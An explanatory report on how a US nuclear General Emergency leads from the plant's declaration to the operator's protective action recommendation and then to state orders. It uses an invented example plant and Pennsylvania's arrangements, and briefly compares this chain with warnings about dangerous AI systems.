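# How a nuclear General Emergency sets off pre-planned public protection, and what a similar link for AI warnings would need

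## Declaration, recommendation and order: the three steps and who takes them

In the United States, the companies licensed to operate nuclear power plants, and the states and counties around the plants, keep plans for an accident that spreads radioactive material beyond the site. The operator's staff, who know the reactor, judge how serious the emergency is and assign it to one of four classes. In the highest class, the General Emergency, they also send state and local officials a recommendation about who should leave, who should stay indoors and who should take potassium iodide, a drug that keeps radioactive iodine out of the thyroid gland. The officials, who answer to the public, then decide what to tell people.

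After a plant declares a General Emergency, someone with public authority must still order any evacuation, and that person is free to disagree with the plant. The same division would apply to AI warnings. The company that built a system may be the first to know that it is dangerous, but a government would have to decide how much to do on the company's word, and how fast.

The nuclear arrangement grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when a reactor core partly melted and officials had to improvise their advice to nearby residents. The following year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, tightened its rules. The NRC's *Emergency Planning* (1980) gives its purpose as assuring that "adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. No US plant has declared a General Emergency since,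 so evidence of how the full American system would perform in one comes from exercises.

### The four emergency classes

A Notification of Unusual Event, the mildest class, means that something has happened that could reduce the plant's safety, or that someone has made a security threat, but staff expect no release that would require a response off-site. An Alert means that safety has dropped substantially or may do so, but any release should cause only a small fraction of the doses at which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends action to protect the public. A Site Area Emergency means that equipment needed to protect the public has failed or probably will, but staff still expect doses beyond the site boundary to stay below the EPA's levels. In a General Emergency, staff no longer expect doses beyond the boundary to stay below those levels.

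Draft guidelines for this scheme went out for public comment in September 1979. The NRC and FEMA (the Federal Emergency Management Agency) then included a revised version in the criteria they use to review state and local plans.

Every later step depends on the definition of the top class, General Emergency. The NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025), a Federal Register notice, gives two alternative conditions. One is that substantial damage to the reactor core, or melting, is under way or imminent, and the containment (the heavy structure around the reactor that keeps radioactive material in) could lose its integrity. The other is that the operator has actually lost physical control of the plant through hostile action. The NRC says releases during a General Emergency can reasonably be expected to exceed EPA's levels beyond the site.

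A General Emergency does not require a release to have happened. A core that is about to melt qualifies if the containment, though still intact, could fail. An attack qualifies if the attackers control the plant, even if they have damaged nothing.

The NRC's *Emergency plans* regulation (10 CFR 50.47) requires each operator to use a standard scheme of preset triggers, called emergency action levels, based on the state of the plant's systems and on what the plant is discharging. When a reading or an equipment failure matches a trigger, staff declare the corresponding emergency class. This makes the declaration close to automatic, although the person in charge can also use their judgement to declare an emergency when conditions warrant one and no listed trigger quite fits.

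### Who recommends and who orders

After declaring a General Emergency, the operator's staff must give the state or local government a protective action recommendation within 15 minutes, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Facility Response*. This step is also close to automatic, because staff follow a procedure written beforehand for their plant. The procedure is based on NRC guidance and translates conditions at the plant into advice about particular areas.

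The protective action order is the first step that involves discretion. The plant's recommendation goes to what the NRC calls the offsite decision-maker. The NRC gives a governor and an incident commander as examples, and the official varies by state. That official may order what the plant recommended, order something wider or narrower, or hold off.

State and county officials hold the legal power to order an evacuation, and they direct the police, the buses and the reception centres. No federal agency makes this decision. The NRC licenses and regulates the plant, FEMA judges whether the state and county plans are adequate, and EPA publishes the doses at which it thinks action is worthwhile.

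State and local officials are free to decide, but less so in practice than on paper. Under 10 CFR 50.47(b)(4), their plans must call for them to rely on the operator's information when deciding the "minimum initial offsite response measures". A governor has few reactor engineers available and, in the first hour, would have little other information anyway. 10 CFR 50.47(b)(10) does the most to turn a warning into a prepared response. It requires planners to develop a range of protective actions for the public and emergency workers in the area around the plant, and to consider evacuation, sheltering and, as a supplement, potassium iodide. Planners must also have guidelines in place for choosing among these during an emergency, and the operator must estimate how long an evacuation would take and keep the estimate up to date.

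So the official who answers the phone still has to make the decision, but chooses from a short list of options that planners drew up years earlier. Other paragraphs of the same Code of Federal Regulations section require planners to settle the content of the first public messages in advance, tell residents periodically how they will hear of an emergency and what to do first, and hold regular exercises.

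The NRC cannot impose any of this on a state directly, but it does have authority over the company. It may not issue an initial operating licence for a reactor until it finds "reasonable assurance" that adequate protective measures can and will be taken, and it relies on FEMA's review for the state and county side of that finding. A company's licence therefore depends on the readiness of governments that neither the company nor the NRC controls.

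### The doses at which EPA advises action

EPA calls its levels protective action guides. A guide is the projected dose to an individual at which the agency recommends a specific action to reduce or avoid that dose. The current values come from EPA's *PAG Manual* (2017), which replaced editions of 1992, 2013 and 2016. For the early phase of an accident, meaning the first hours or days, they are these:

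| Protective action | Projected dose at which EPA recommends it |
|---|---|
| Evacuation or sheltering in place | 1 to 5 rem (10 to 50 millisieverts) over four days, with action to begin at 1 rem |
| Potassium iodide, as a supplement | 5 rem (50 millisieverts) to a child's thyroid from radioactive iodine |

A rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for the harm it does to the body. The average American receives roughly 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources combined. The projected dose in the first row of the table includes external radiation from the passing plume and from material on the ground, plus the dose that inhaled particles will keep delivering inside the body.

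Suppose staff project a dose of 2 rem over four days for people three miles downwind and 0.3 rem for people at twelve miles. The nearer group's projected dose is above the level at which protective action should begin, so officials should evacuate them, shelter them or combine the two, whichever leaves most people with the lowest exposure. The farther group's dose is below that level, but EPA explicitly allows officials to ask them to stay indoors as far as practicable.

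EPA set the values to prevent the acute effects of radiation, reduce the risk of chronic ones, and ensure that protective actions do more good than harm. Those actions carry risks of their own. EPA notes that moving 50,000 people carries a statistical risk of injury or death from the transport alone. That risk is also a reason to treat the values as guides. They have no legal force, and EPA does not want officials to apply them as strict numerical criteria. It also says they do not mark a boundary between safe and unsafe. An official who orders an evacuation at half a rem, or keeps people indoors at two rem because the roads are icy, breaks no federal rule.

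### Acting before anyone can measure

EPA's guide is expressed as a dose, but early in an accident there may be no dose reading to compare with it. EPA expects responders at this stage to have little or no data on actual releases and to rely on crude estimates. It therefore tells them to base immediate decisions primarily on the status of the incident and whether conditions are expected to worsen.

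Because of how a General Emergency is defined, staff who declare one are in effect forecasting that doses beyond the fence could exceed EPA's guides. They base the forecast on the plant's condition, so state officials can act before anyone is able to measure radiation outside the plant.

The planners of the 1970s also prepared for fast-moving accidents. The NRC traces its requirement for rapid notification to accident scenarios in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study and to the assumption that a release to the air could start as little as 30 minutes after an accident began. The agency now acknowledges that its more recent accident studies and the designs of advanced reactors probably would not support that figure and point to more time. According to EPA, conditions at nuclear power plants generally deteriorate for hours to days before any release.

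The argument from speed is thus weaker than it was when the rules were written, but the argument from missing data still holds, because there is nothing to measure offsite before a release. Evacuation also takes time, and it protects people best if they are gone before the plume arrives, since people caught on the road may receive a larger dose than they would have indoors. Waiting for proof can use up the hours in which leaving was the better choice. But officials who act without it will sometimes evacuate people for a release that never comes, and expose them to the ordinary risks of evacuation.

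### How far out the planning goes

*Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency* (Collins, Grimes and Galpin, 1978), which planners usually cite as NUREG-0396, set out how much of the area around a reactor needs an emergency plan. It presented the work of a joint NRC and EPA task force formed two years earlier. The report introduced the emergency planning zone, a generic area within which authorities prepare actions that would reduce radiation doses in a serious reactor accident. The task force hoped plans would vary less from site to site and did not expect them to need large new resources. Neither agency had formally adopted the recommendations when the report came out, but the NRC wrote the zones into its rules in 1980.

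For a large reactor, the zone for airborne releases is about 10 miles in radius. It is seldom an exact circle because planners must account for population, terrain, access routes and jurisdictional boundaries. A second zone of about 50 miles covers contaminated food and water. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, explains in *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* that the most significant effects of an accident would fall within roughly 10 miles, and that beyond that the main worry would be what people eat and drink.

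The ten-mile limit applies to detailed preparation, and officials may act beyond it. The planning done inside the zone gives them a strong starting point for doing so, according to the NRC's *Emergency Planning Zones*. After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, petitioners who considered this inadequate asked the NRC to enlarge the zones. The NRC refused in 2014, concluding that the basis for their current size was still valid for existing reactors.

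The NRC already sizes emergency planning zones case by case for gas-cooled reactors and for reactors below 250 megawatts of thermal power. It also has a separate performance-based framework for small modular reactors and other newer designs. In July 2026 it proposed opening that framework to every reactor and making zones easier to scale to a plant's risk, while keeping the "reasonable assurance" test, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told POWER that the commission aimed to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

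If a plant's emergency planning zone stops at the site boundary, the federal planning standards in 10 CFR 50.47 no longer apply to offsite plans, and neither does the provision for FEMA's findings on them. The operator would still have its own emergency plan, but the neighbours would depend on whatever general emergency arrangements their county has.

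## From declaration to recommendation at a US plant

At a large reactor with a ten-mile zone, the staff on shift give the state its first advice on evacuation while also dealing with a damaged plant. To make this manageable, the NRC and FEMA published a flowchart in 2011 as the core of Supplement 3 to the NRC's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (NUREG-0654). In July 2025 the NRC still described Supplement 3 as its current guidance.

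The flowchart is a template, and the NRC warns against using it without changes. Each operator should turn it into a procedure for its own plant that accounts for local roads, towns and travel times. The guidance is not compulsory, so an operator may use a different method if it can show NRC staff that the method meets the regulations. Existing plants may also keep following older guidance the agency has already accepted. The NRC suggests that state and local officials use the flowchart to prepare their own decisions.

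### The 15-minute duty

Appendix E to 10 CFR Part 50 requires an operator to be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. It does not require the notice to include a protective action recommendation, although summaries of the rules often say the operator has 15 minutes to make one. In its guidance, the NRC expects the notice of a General Emergency to include a recommendation, and operators show that they can do this in evaluated exercises every two years. Answering public comments in 2025, the NRC confirmed that operators typically decide on a recommendation within the 15 minutes, but that no regulation requires them to.

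The 15-minute limit starts at the declaration, so it excludes the time the crew spends working out what has gone wrong. The NRC now doubts the accident timing on which the limit was based, but an operator still needs a procedure that produces a recommendation within minutes from facts the crew already has.

### Agreeing the answers in advance

A crew that has just declared a General Emergency should make its recommendation without first consulting the state. The NRC writes in Supplement 3 that "in no case" does it intend operators to delay a recommendation in order to confer. State officials will make their own decision anyway, and they can start only once they have the recommendation. The shift crew is also small. Later, when the operator has called in its full emergency organisation, there may be people free to discuss a change with the state, which the guidance allows.

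State and county officials give their input months or years earlier, while the operator is writing the procedure. They can settle how long the police need to set up traffic control, and whether the crew should hold back an evacuation recommendation until that time has passed. At many sites, so few people live within two miles that officials may not consider traffic control necessary there. Officials can also decide that residents should stay indoors at first if armed attackers hold the plant. They can tell the operator to leave bad weather out of its procedure. Where the wind often shifts faster than people can leave, they can agree to include extra areas from the start, because repeated changes make the advice less credible and may prompt people elsewhere to leave as well.

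The NRC treats the finished procedure as the operator's commitment to send those officials recommendations immediately, in the agreed form. The operator should document its efforts to reach agreement so that the NRC and FEMA can review them. If a state or county declines to take part, the operator may fill in the missing decision points from that government's FEMA-approved plans. The operator can then still make a recommendation, though it may be one that officials would no longer choose.

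Recommendations planned in advance can also be wrong on the day. The crew does not have to check whether snow has closed the roads or a wildfire is burning across the evacuation route, and must account for such obstacles only if officials have already reported them. An operator could therefore recommend evacuating along a road that the county closed ten minutes earlier, and the official who receives the recommendation would have to catch the mistake.

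### Following the flowchart

The crew first decides whether it faces what the NRC calls a rapidly progressing severe incident. In such an incident, the crew can no longer cool the core, and either the containment has quickly failed or radioactive material has a path around it. Planners assume a significant release in about an hour. If the crew cannot immediately confirm that such an incident is happening, it must assume that it is not.

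Under that default, nearly every General Emergency follows the ordinary procedure, which fits the odds. *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness*, the 2010 draft of Supplement 3 by Sullivan, Jones and Walton, says that a General Emergency is unlikely, one that leads to a severe core melt is less likely, and one in which the containment also fails rapidly is less likely still. But the default can lead to the wrong recommendation where evacuation is slow. If the area nearest a plant takes four hours to clear and the crew fails to recognise a fast release, the crew would recommend evacuation when the guidance would have kept people indoors.

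On the ordinary route, the crew next considers whether anything stands in the way of an evacuation. The NRC lists three kinds of impediment:

- The police and others who would support an evacuation are not yet in place. This can happen if the General Emergency is the first the state has heard of any trouble, or if it follows too soon after an earlier notice.
- Armed attackers are at the plant, and officials have agreed beforehand that sheltering should come first.
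- Officials have told the operator that weather or some other hazard makes travel unsafe.

If an impediment exists, the operator recommends sheltering for everyone within two miles of the plant and for people downwind out to five miles. Sheltering means going indoors wherever one is, closing the windows, turning off heating or air conditioning as the season allows, and listening for instructions. People at work or in a shop should shelter there rather than drive home.

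The operator switches to an evacuation recommendation when the impediment is gone. For traffic control, the operator uses a timer to determine when that is. If officials said they needed an hour, the crew changes its recommendation an hour after the notice, without calling to check whether the police have arrived. The operator and officials may set a similar timer for an attack. There is no timer for weather, because only officials can judge when the roads are safe.

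If nothing impedes evacuation, the operator recommends evacuating everyone within two miles, in every direction, and sheltering people downwind out to five miles. "Downwind" covers the 22.5-degree compass sector that the wind is blowing towards, plus its neighbours, usually three or four sectors in all. In practice, the operator includes the whole of any local planning area that these sectors touch. Everyone else in the ten-mile zone is told to "monitor and prepare", which means following the news, getting ready to leave or shelter, and keeping off the roads.

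The second stage begins when most people within two miles of the plant should have left. The operator times this using its evacuation time estimate for that area, counting from when it notified officials of the first evacuation recommendation. If the conditions for a General Emergency still hold when that time is up, the operator recommends evacuating the downwind sectors between two and five miles. The shift crew relies on the estimate and does not check how the first evacuation is going. If the crew has restored core cooling by then, it may not need to extend the evacuation. It would still assess radiation levels, and would recommend further action only where doses could exceed EPA's guides.

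Beyond five miles, no timer applies, and the operator relies on dose projections and its judgement of the containment. It can act on readings from the plant's discharge monitors if other evidence confirms a release, and the NRC does not want it to wait unduly for field teams to take measurements. If the containment holds a large amount of radioactive material and the operator believes that it may fail, the operator should recommend protecting a wider area, even if the containment is leaking no faster than its design allows. A change in the wind does not justify widening the area if the material released or still inside is too little to push doses above EPA's guides.

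### The clock behind the second stage

An evacuation time estimate is a calculation of how long people would take to leave a given area. For decisions, the NRC uses the time by which 90 percent of the public has left. The last 10 percent, whom planners call the evacuation tail, take disproportionately long because they need more time to get ready. They include farmers and people closing up a business. Plans still have to provide for them. But if the operator waited for all of them to leave before advising the next group to go, many more people would spend longer near the plant. The NRC concluded that using the 90 percent figure reduces the public's total exposure.

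Each operator should prepare separate figures for day and night that exclude special events, such as a festival that draws many visitors to the area. State and local officials have to allow for those events themselves.

Operators redo their evacuation time estimates after each ten-year census. Between censuses, they must currently also track population changes and issue an update if the evacuation time has changed enough. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, would drop these updates. The NRC found that few plants had met the test for one, and it points out that the census-year studies already show how the time would change as the population grows. Dropping the updates is reasonable for the timer on the ordinary route, where ten minutes either way matters little, but more worrying for the fast-release route, where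 the same estimate is used to decide whether people should leave at all.

### One plant in three emergencies

Alder Point is an invented plant. Evacuating 90 percent of the people within two miles takes 1 hour 45 minutes, and evacuating the downwind sectors between two and five miles takes 3 hours 30 minutes. In each of the three emergencies below, the operator declares a General Emergency at 10:00 and notifies the state at 10:15.

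The first is a slow accident. Alder Point declared a Site Area Emergency, one class below a General Emergency, at 8:30, so police are already at the main junctions when cooling fails. The core is heading for damage, but the containment is intact. At 10:15 the operator recommends that everyone within two miles leave and that people downwind out to five miles stay indoors. If nothing has improved by 12:00, when the estimated 1 hour 45 minutes ends, the operator recommends evacuating the downwind sectors, and 90 percent of the people there should be out by about 15:30. If the crew restores cooling at 11:30, most people in those sectors may not have to leave home.

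The noon recommendation could come too early. The clock starts when the operator notifies officials, who still have to decide and then warn the public. If residents hear the order at 10:45 and take the full 1 hour 45 minutes to leave, the two-mile area is 90 percent evacuated at 12:30, half an hour after the operator has recommended sending the next group onto the same roads. Sullivan and colleagues avoided this in the 2010 draft by starting the clock when the public heard the news. The final version is easier for a shift crew to follow because the crew knows when it notified officials. State officials, who can see the traffic, can still hold back the second order.

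Now suppose that a pipe break has opened a path around the containment and that the crew can no longer cool the core. The crew can confirm both, so it takes the fast-release route and compares its evacuation times with two limits. Within two miles, it should recommend evacuation if 90 percent of people can leave within two hours. At Alder Point that takes 1 hour 45 minutes, so the crew should recommend evacuation. Downwind between two and five miles, the limit is three hours and evacuation would take three and a half, so the crew should recommend staying indoors. Downwind between five and ten miles, it should recommend sheltering regardless of the estimated evacuation time.

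People within five miles get the same advice as in the slow accident. Those between five and ten miles downwind are now told to go indoors instead of just getting ready. There is no noon deadline for evacuating people who are sheltering. They leave when it is safer to do so, starting with those most at risk.

Alder Point is close to both limits. If evacuating the downwind sectors took 2 hours 50 minutes at night, the crew would recommend evacuating them at once for the same accident at 2 a.m. If new housing raised the two-mile evacuation time from 1 hour 45 minutes to 2 hours 5 minutes, the crew would advise the people living closest to the plant to shelter in place during the worst accident in the plan. An operator may do its own analysis and set different limits, which would be worthwhile at a plant like this one. The NRC also warns that a temperature inversion, heavy rain or still air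 can make evacuation the better choice even when the limits call for sheltering.

In the third emergency, armed attackers take control of the plant without damaging the core. County officials had said, when helping to write the procedure, that they preferred sheltering at first in an attack, perhaps because the police would be needed elsewhere and nobody could be sure which roads were safe. They also agreed on a one-hour timer. The operator therefore recommends sheltering at 10:15 within two miles of the plant and up to five miles downwind. At 11:15 it recommends evacuating the two-mile area. If the emergency continues, it recommends evacuating the downwind sectors 1 hour 45 minutes later, at 13:00. A county that preferred immediate evacuation could have had that written into the procedure instead.

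| Area around Alder Point | Slow accident | Fast release | Armed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 miles, all directions | Evacuate | Evacuate | Shelter |
| 2 to 5 miles downwind | Shelter | Shelter | Shelter |
| 5 to 10 miles downwind | Monitor and prepare | Shelter | Monitor and prepare |
| Rest of the zone | Monitor and prepare | Monitor and prepare | Monitor and prepare |
| Next step | 12:00: evacuate 2 to 5 miles downwind | Evacuate in stages when safer, at no fixed time | 11:15: evacuate within 2 miles; 13:00: 2 to 5 miles downwind |

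An attack could also cause a fast release. The crew would then take the fast-release route, because it makes that decision first. The crew could still consider impediments as far as time allowed, and the attack might change the advice for the two-mile area from evacuation to shelter.

### Why prompt evacuation gave way to staged evacuation

The 1996 version of Supplement 3 was simpler. In a severe accident, operators were to recommend immediate evacuation of everyone within two miles and everyone downwind out to five miles, and to consider sheltering only in special circumstances such as severe weather. Accident research supported this approach, showing that prompt evacuation near the plant reduces the risk of early radiation injury much more than sheltering does in all but a very limited set of conditions.

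The NRC had written the advice for severe accidents, but operators and regulators came to expect an evacuation in any General Emergency. A General Emergency is not always a severe accident. For instance, an operator declares one if the plant has been without outside power for long enough, even though the core may still be undamaged and the power may come back. According to the NRC's *Review of NUREG-0654, Supplement 3* (2007), the advice also led some operators to design notification forms that restricted the use of sheltering. Meanwhile, in densely populated areas, people were asking whether residents could leave the zone in time.

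The NRC had begun the review in late 2004 with Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and it ran to three volumes. For the first, the researchers compared seven strategies:

- immediate evacuation straight outwards, which was the existing advice;
- evacuation sideways, at right angles to the path of the plume;
- staged evacuation, in which the people closest to the plant leave first while others shelter and then follow;
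- sheltering at home or wherever people happen to be, followed by evacuation either outwards or sideways (two strategies);
- sheltering in large buildings such as schools, which block more radiation than houses do, again followed by evacuation either outwards or sideways (two more).

They tested these on a hypothetical site with 100 residents per square kilometre, or about 80,000 people in the ten-mile zone. They used MACCS2, a computer program that estimates the health effects of a radioactive release. They varied the evacuation time from four to ten hours and considered three kinds of accident: one with a fast release, one that developed more slowly, and one in which the containment held.

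Staged evacuation did better than immediate outward evacuation in all cases, though sometimes only slightly. For a large, fast and short release, evacuation was the best choice only if people could complete it in less than about four hours. Otherwise they were better off staying indoors until the plume had passed, provided they then left quickly. The benefit of sheltering shrank quickly if the later evacuation went badly.

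These results compare strategies, and the researchers warned against reading absolute casualty numbers into them. They took their release data largely from NRC work published around 1990, and they conceded that the models behind it were out of date. But they argued that the ranking depends mainly on when a release starts relative to the evacuation, so the size of the release only had to be right to within a factor of ten. They ran extra calculations to check this. The assumption of an evenly spread population is harder to defend, since a real plant may have a town on one side and empty fields on the other. To address this, the NRC has each operator adapt the flowchart to its own site.

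If the health benefit of staging is sometimes small, the case for it must rest partly on its practical advantages, as the NRC says. Officials can quickly decide to evacuate a two-mile circle. Doing so requires fewer police and fewer places in reception centres than evacuating a larger area, and it gives officials time to set up traffic control before the next group leaves. It also disrupts fewer lives if the crew brings the plant back under control.

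The first steps of the flowchart leave out sideways evacuation and the special shelters. In 2007 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, had supported a revision of the guidance but warned against making the strategies so complicated that they slowed decisions. Under the final text, officials may consider sideways evacuation after a period of sheltering, if the roads allow, but no one has to plan for it.

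The two-hour and three-hour limits came later. Sullivan, Jones and colleagues (2010), in *Review of NUREG-0654, Supplement 3*, the third and final volume, dealt only with fast releases. For this work the researchers ran a range of releases past sites of different population density, with various weather conditions, travel speeds and lengths of time indoors. The speed of the evacuation and the time spent sheltering influenced the results most. The calculations replaced the earlier four-hour rule of thumb with separate advice for each distance:

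| Distance from the plant | Most protective action in a fast release |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 miles | Evacuate at once if 90 percent can leave within 2 hours; otherwise shelter first |
| 2 to 5 miles | Evacuate at once if 90 percent can leave within 3 hours; otherwise shelter first |
| 5 to 10 miles | Shelter, then evacuate when it is safe |

The calculations also showed that evacuation is the best response to a fast release if 90 percent of the people in the entire ten-mile zone can leave within about three hours. Yet operators following the notes to the flowchart would recommend sheltering between five and ten miles downwind "for all cases". An operator in a thinly populated area could reasonably use its own analysis to depart from the note.

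### People who leave without an order

Staged evacuation works only if the second group waits. Planners call it shadow evacuation when people leave areas that officials have not told to evacuate. Their cars slow the people in more danger. The computer models could rank strategies, but could not show whether residents six miles from the plant would stay at home while their neighbours from two miles away drove past.

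The second volume of the review (2008) therefore dealt with the public. The NRC's first volume set out a plan for focus groups with residents and emergency workers, followed by a national telephone survey of about 800 people living in emergency planning zones. Most respondents said they knew the emergency information that residents receive, and many kept it within reach. These answers are encouraging, but they were given on an ordinary day and are weak evidence of how people would act with sirens sounding.

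The survey found stronger evidence of a problem with registering people who would need help. About 6 percent of residents might have a disability or similar need and live outside an institution. Fewer than a third of them had registered with the local authorities, though most said they were willing to. Planners had relied mainly on residents to fill in and mail a registration card, and the NRC now advises them not to depend on any single method.

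Much of the NRC's advice on shadow evacuation concerns what officials tell people. "Monitor and prepare" exists partly because the agency believes that people who receive no instruction are more likely to leave. In an appendix to the 2010 draft, Sullivan and colleagues drew on research into public warnings to list what a message needs. It should describe the hazard, identify who is and is not at risk, explain what to do and how long people have, and come from a source the public trusts. Officials should repeat it often, because people who hear a warning several times are more likely to understand and believe it.

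Pupils have mobile phones, so parents will probably hear of a school evacuation before the buses arrive, and some will drive in to collect their children. The NRC suggests explaining to parents in advance why it is better to let the school carry out its plan. It also advises against routinely sheltering everyone outside the evacuation area, since that would stop families from reuniting.

### Starting early and stopping late

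Some precautions can begin before a General Emergency. At many sites, officials plan to sound the sirens, close schools and parks, and prepare hospitals and similar facilities for possible evacuation as soon as the operator declares a Site Area Emergency. At some sites, they have committed to clearing beaches at that stage. The NRC does not require these steps but considers them prudent in the more serious scenarios.

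The NRC reviewed the Site Area Emergencies declared since 1980 and found that none had required off-site precautions, which is some reason for restraint. Sullivan and colleagues attributed some of the declarations to overly cautious triggers that operators have since largely replaced. They proposed that officials first ask the operator whether the event was likely to lead to core damage, and take precautions if it was or if the operator could not tell. The final guidance leaves out that test. It describes what many sites already plan and tells operators not to treat it as cancelling any existing commitment. Starting early also has a practical benefit. At Alder Point, the police were at the junctions by 10:00 because of the notice at 8:30. Without that notice, the operator's first recommendation would have been to shelter, because the county needed an hour to set up.

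Ending the emergency takes two separate decisions. The operator may downgrade or end the General Emergency, but should first consult widely and make sure that the plant will stay safe. The crew must not pause to consult before recommending an evacuation, but it has time to do so once the danger recedes. Only the state and local authorities may end the protective actions, with the operator advising them on the condition of the plant, so people may remain away from home for some time after the reactor is stable.

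Sheltering in a fast release is the exception, because people who stay indoors too long afterwards continue to receive a dose from the material around them. The 2010 draft gave a rough minimum of four hours, since sheltering reduced exposure in the cases the researchers modelled only if it lasted longer than that. At Alder Point, that would have kept people indoors until at least 14:15. The final guidance gives no number, so officials have to decide when to end sheltering based on what they know of the release, readings from field teams, and the available police and buses. The operator should discuss the decision with them.

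## From recommendation to public order: Pennsylvania's plan and FEMA's checks

In Pennsylvania, the operator's recommendation eventually reaches the governor. The state has four operating nuclear plants: Beaver Valley, Limerick, Peach Bottom and Susquehanna. A fifth, Three Mile Island, entered decommissioning in September 2019, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Safety* by the Pennsylvania Emergency Management Agency (PEMA), which writes the state's plan for plant accidents. When all five plants were running, about 645,000 people lived within 10 miles of one, according to the state's environment department (Pennsylvania DEP, 2011).

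Under the state's plan, Annex E, counties and municipalities have many plans of their own. When the power company PPL applied to build a reactor, Bell Bend, next to the Susquehanna plant, it sent the NRC the offsite plans for the area. The file list for that application, the NRC's *PPL* (2012), has a 523-page state plan, nine county files and 24 municipal files. Together, the files for this one site run to about 5,000 pages.

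### From the plant's call to the governor

State law makes PEMA the point of contact between the plants and the rest of government, including other state agencies, counties, municipalities and school districts. PEMA must also review the county plans every year and keep Annex E up to date (Justia, *2018 Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes*, 2018).

Pennsylvania's Bureau of Radiation Protection, part of the state's environment department, gives advice on radiation. Its Nuclear Safety Division plans for plant accidents and takes part in drills with PEMA and FEMA, according to the bureau's *Emergency Response*. In an accident, bureau staff work from an assessment centre inside the state's emergency operations centre and can send their own teams to measure radiation. The governor therefore has technical advisers who do not work for the plant's operator. Before a release, though, the bureau still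 depends on the operator for information about conditions inside the reactor.

The governor's role is clearest in the plan of a small community near Susquehanna. Under Briar Creek Township's *Radiological Emergency Response Plan* (1996, updated 2008), local officials normally decide on protective actions with advice from the county's emergency coordinator, as they would in a flood or a chemical spill, but the governor decides in an accident at Susquehanna.

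There is a good reason for the exception, because Susquehanna's ten-mile zone covers parts of two counties, Luzerne and Columbia, and a township that evacuated on its own could fill the roads its neighbours needed. The state's emergency management code also lets the governor compel people to leave a threatened area. The drawback is that someone has to reach the governor and explain the situation before anything can happen.

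The township keeps its other duties even when the decision moves to a higher level. PEMA's *Pennsylvania Emergency Management Handbook for Elected Officials 2010* (2010) says that every county, city, borough, incorporated town and township in the state must have a trained coordinator, an emergency plan and a working operations centre. Briar Creek's operations centre is a fire station. The county takes charge when an emergency affects more than one township, and PEMA takes charge when it affects more than one county.

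The county calls Briar Creek when the plant declares an Alert, two classes below a General Emergency. In a slow accident, volunteers could be at the fire station hours before the governor has to decide whether to order an evacuation. If the plant's first declaration is a General Emergency, the township has to assemble them while the governor is deciding. This is one reason the operator's flowchart allows for police who are not yet in place.

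### Fifteen minutes for the sirens

Appendix E to 10 CFR Part 50, which sets the operator's 15-minute limit, also requires each plant's zone to have a system that can alert essentially everyone there, and start telling them what to do, within about 15 minutes. Government officials decide when to use the system.

The governor's decision has no time limit of its own. If the plant's notice calls for urgent action, the NRC expects the system to be able to warn the public within 15 minutes of that notice, which leaves almost no time to deliberate. In slower accidents, which the NRC considers more likely, officials have time to judge whether to sound the sirens.

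Alder Point, the invented plant in the previous section, notified its state at 10:15. In the fast release, residents should hear the sirens by 10:30. In the slow accident, if residents hear the order at 10:45 and the alerting takes its full 15 minutes, the governor had 15 minutes to decide. A governor who took an hour would not miss a federal deadline, but the operator's clock for the next stage of the evacuation would keep running.

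Residents who hear a siren are supposed to turn on a radio or television and wait for instructions from the Emergency Alert System, which lets officials interrupt normal programming. Ready PA's *Radiation Emergency*, the state's public guidance, says residents may be told to shelter or evacuate, and advises people within 10 miles of a plant to learn their evacuation routes beforehand.

Officials also write much of the broadcast in advance. An old draft plan from Chester County, near Limerick, has separate announcements for taking shelter, two kinds of evacuation, evacuating schools and returning home. In an emergency, staff would only have to pick the right announcement and fill in the details.

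Residents also get some of this information by post. Talen Energy, which now runs Susquehanna, publishes its *2025 Emergency Preparedness Guide* (2025) jointly with the emergency agencies of Luzerne and Columbia counties. On the company's website, Susquehanna Nuclear's *Protective Actions* tells farmers that they will be able to return to an evacuated area under supervision to look after livestock. This matters for compliance, because a farmer who expects to lose the herd has a strong reason to stay. A press release from Chester County (2024) asks residents to keep off the phone so that lines stay free for emergency workers, and to take potassium iodide only when public health officials and the governor tell them to.

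Some people will miss the sirens, so in Briar Creek the fire service helps to alert residents who are deaf or do not speak English. If the sirens fail, crews drive set routes and warn people street by street. FEMA's benchmark is for them to finish within 45 minutes of the failure being discovered. People who rely on this backup could therefore be warned most of an hour late, which matters mainly in a fast accident.

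### Part of the zone or all of it

The operator's flowchart usually starts with a small evacuation near the plant. Older Pennsylvania planning used broader categories. Chester County's draft had announcements for a "selective" evacuation and a "general" one. A selective evacuation meant moving particular groups, such as pregnant women and pre-school children. Governor Dick Thornburgh advised those two groups to leave the area within five miles of Three Mile Island in 1979. A general evacuation meant clearing the entire zone.

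Chester County wrote that draft when broadcasters still used the Emergency Broadcast System, which the Emergency Alert System replaced in 1997. The draft is therefore well over a decade older than the NRC's 2011 flowchart and is weak evidence of what a governor would order today, but it shows how a state's habits can differ from the operator's recommendation.

Ordering everyone within 10 miles to leave at once is easy to announce, and nobody has to work out which sector they live in. But the people closest to the plant would share the roads with everyone else in the zone, and the NRC's modelling favoured letting them go first. A state that wants the whole-zone option should agree on it with the operator when they write the procedure. Otherwise, the operator's second recommendation may reach a governor who has already ordered something different.

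It is hard to judge how typical Pennsylvania is. For the NRC's 2018 report *Capabilities and Practices of Offsite Response Organizations for Protective Actions*, a consulting firm interviewed officials from nine states and read 23 state plans from 21 states and 35 exercise reports from 25 states. It found that states were largely consistent in using federal guidelines and scientific procedures to decide on protective actions, and in working across levels of government. But the study is weaker evidence that governors would act alike in the first hour, because the nine states had volunteered and the study concentrated on the period after the first emergency decisions, when officials deal with contaminated food and people returning home.

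### The work after the order

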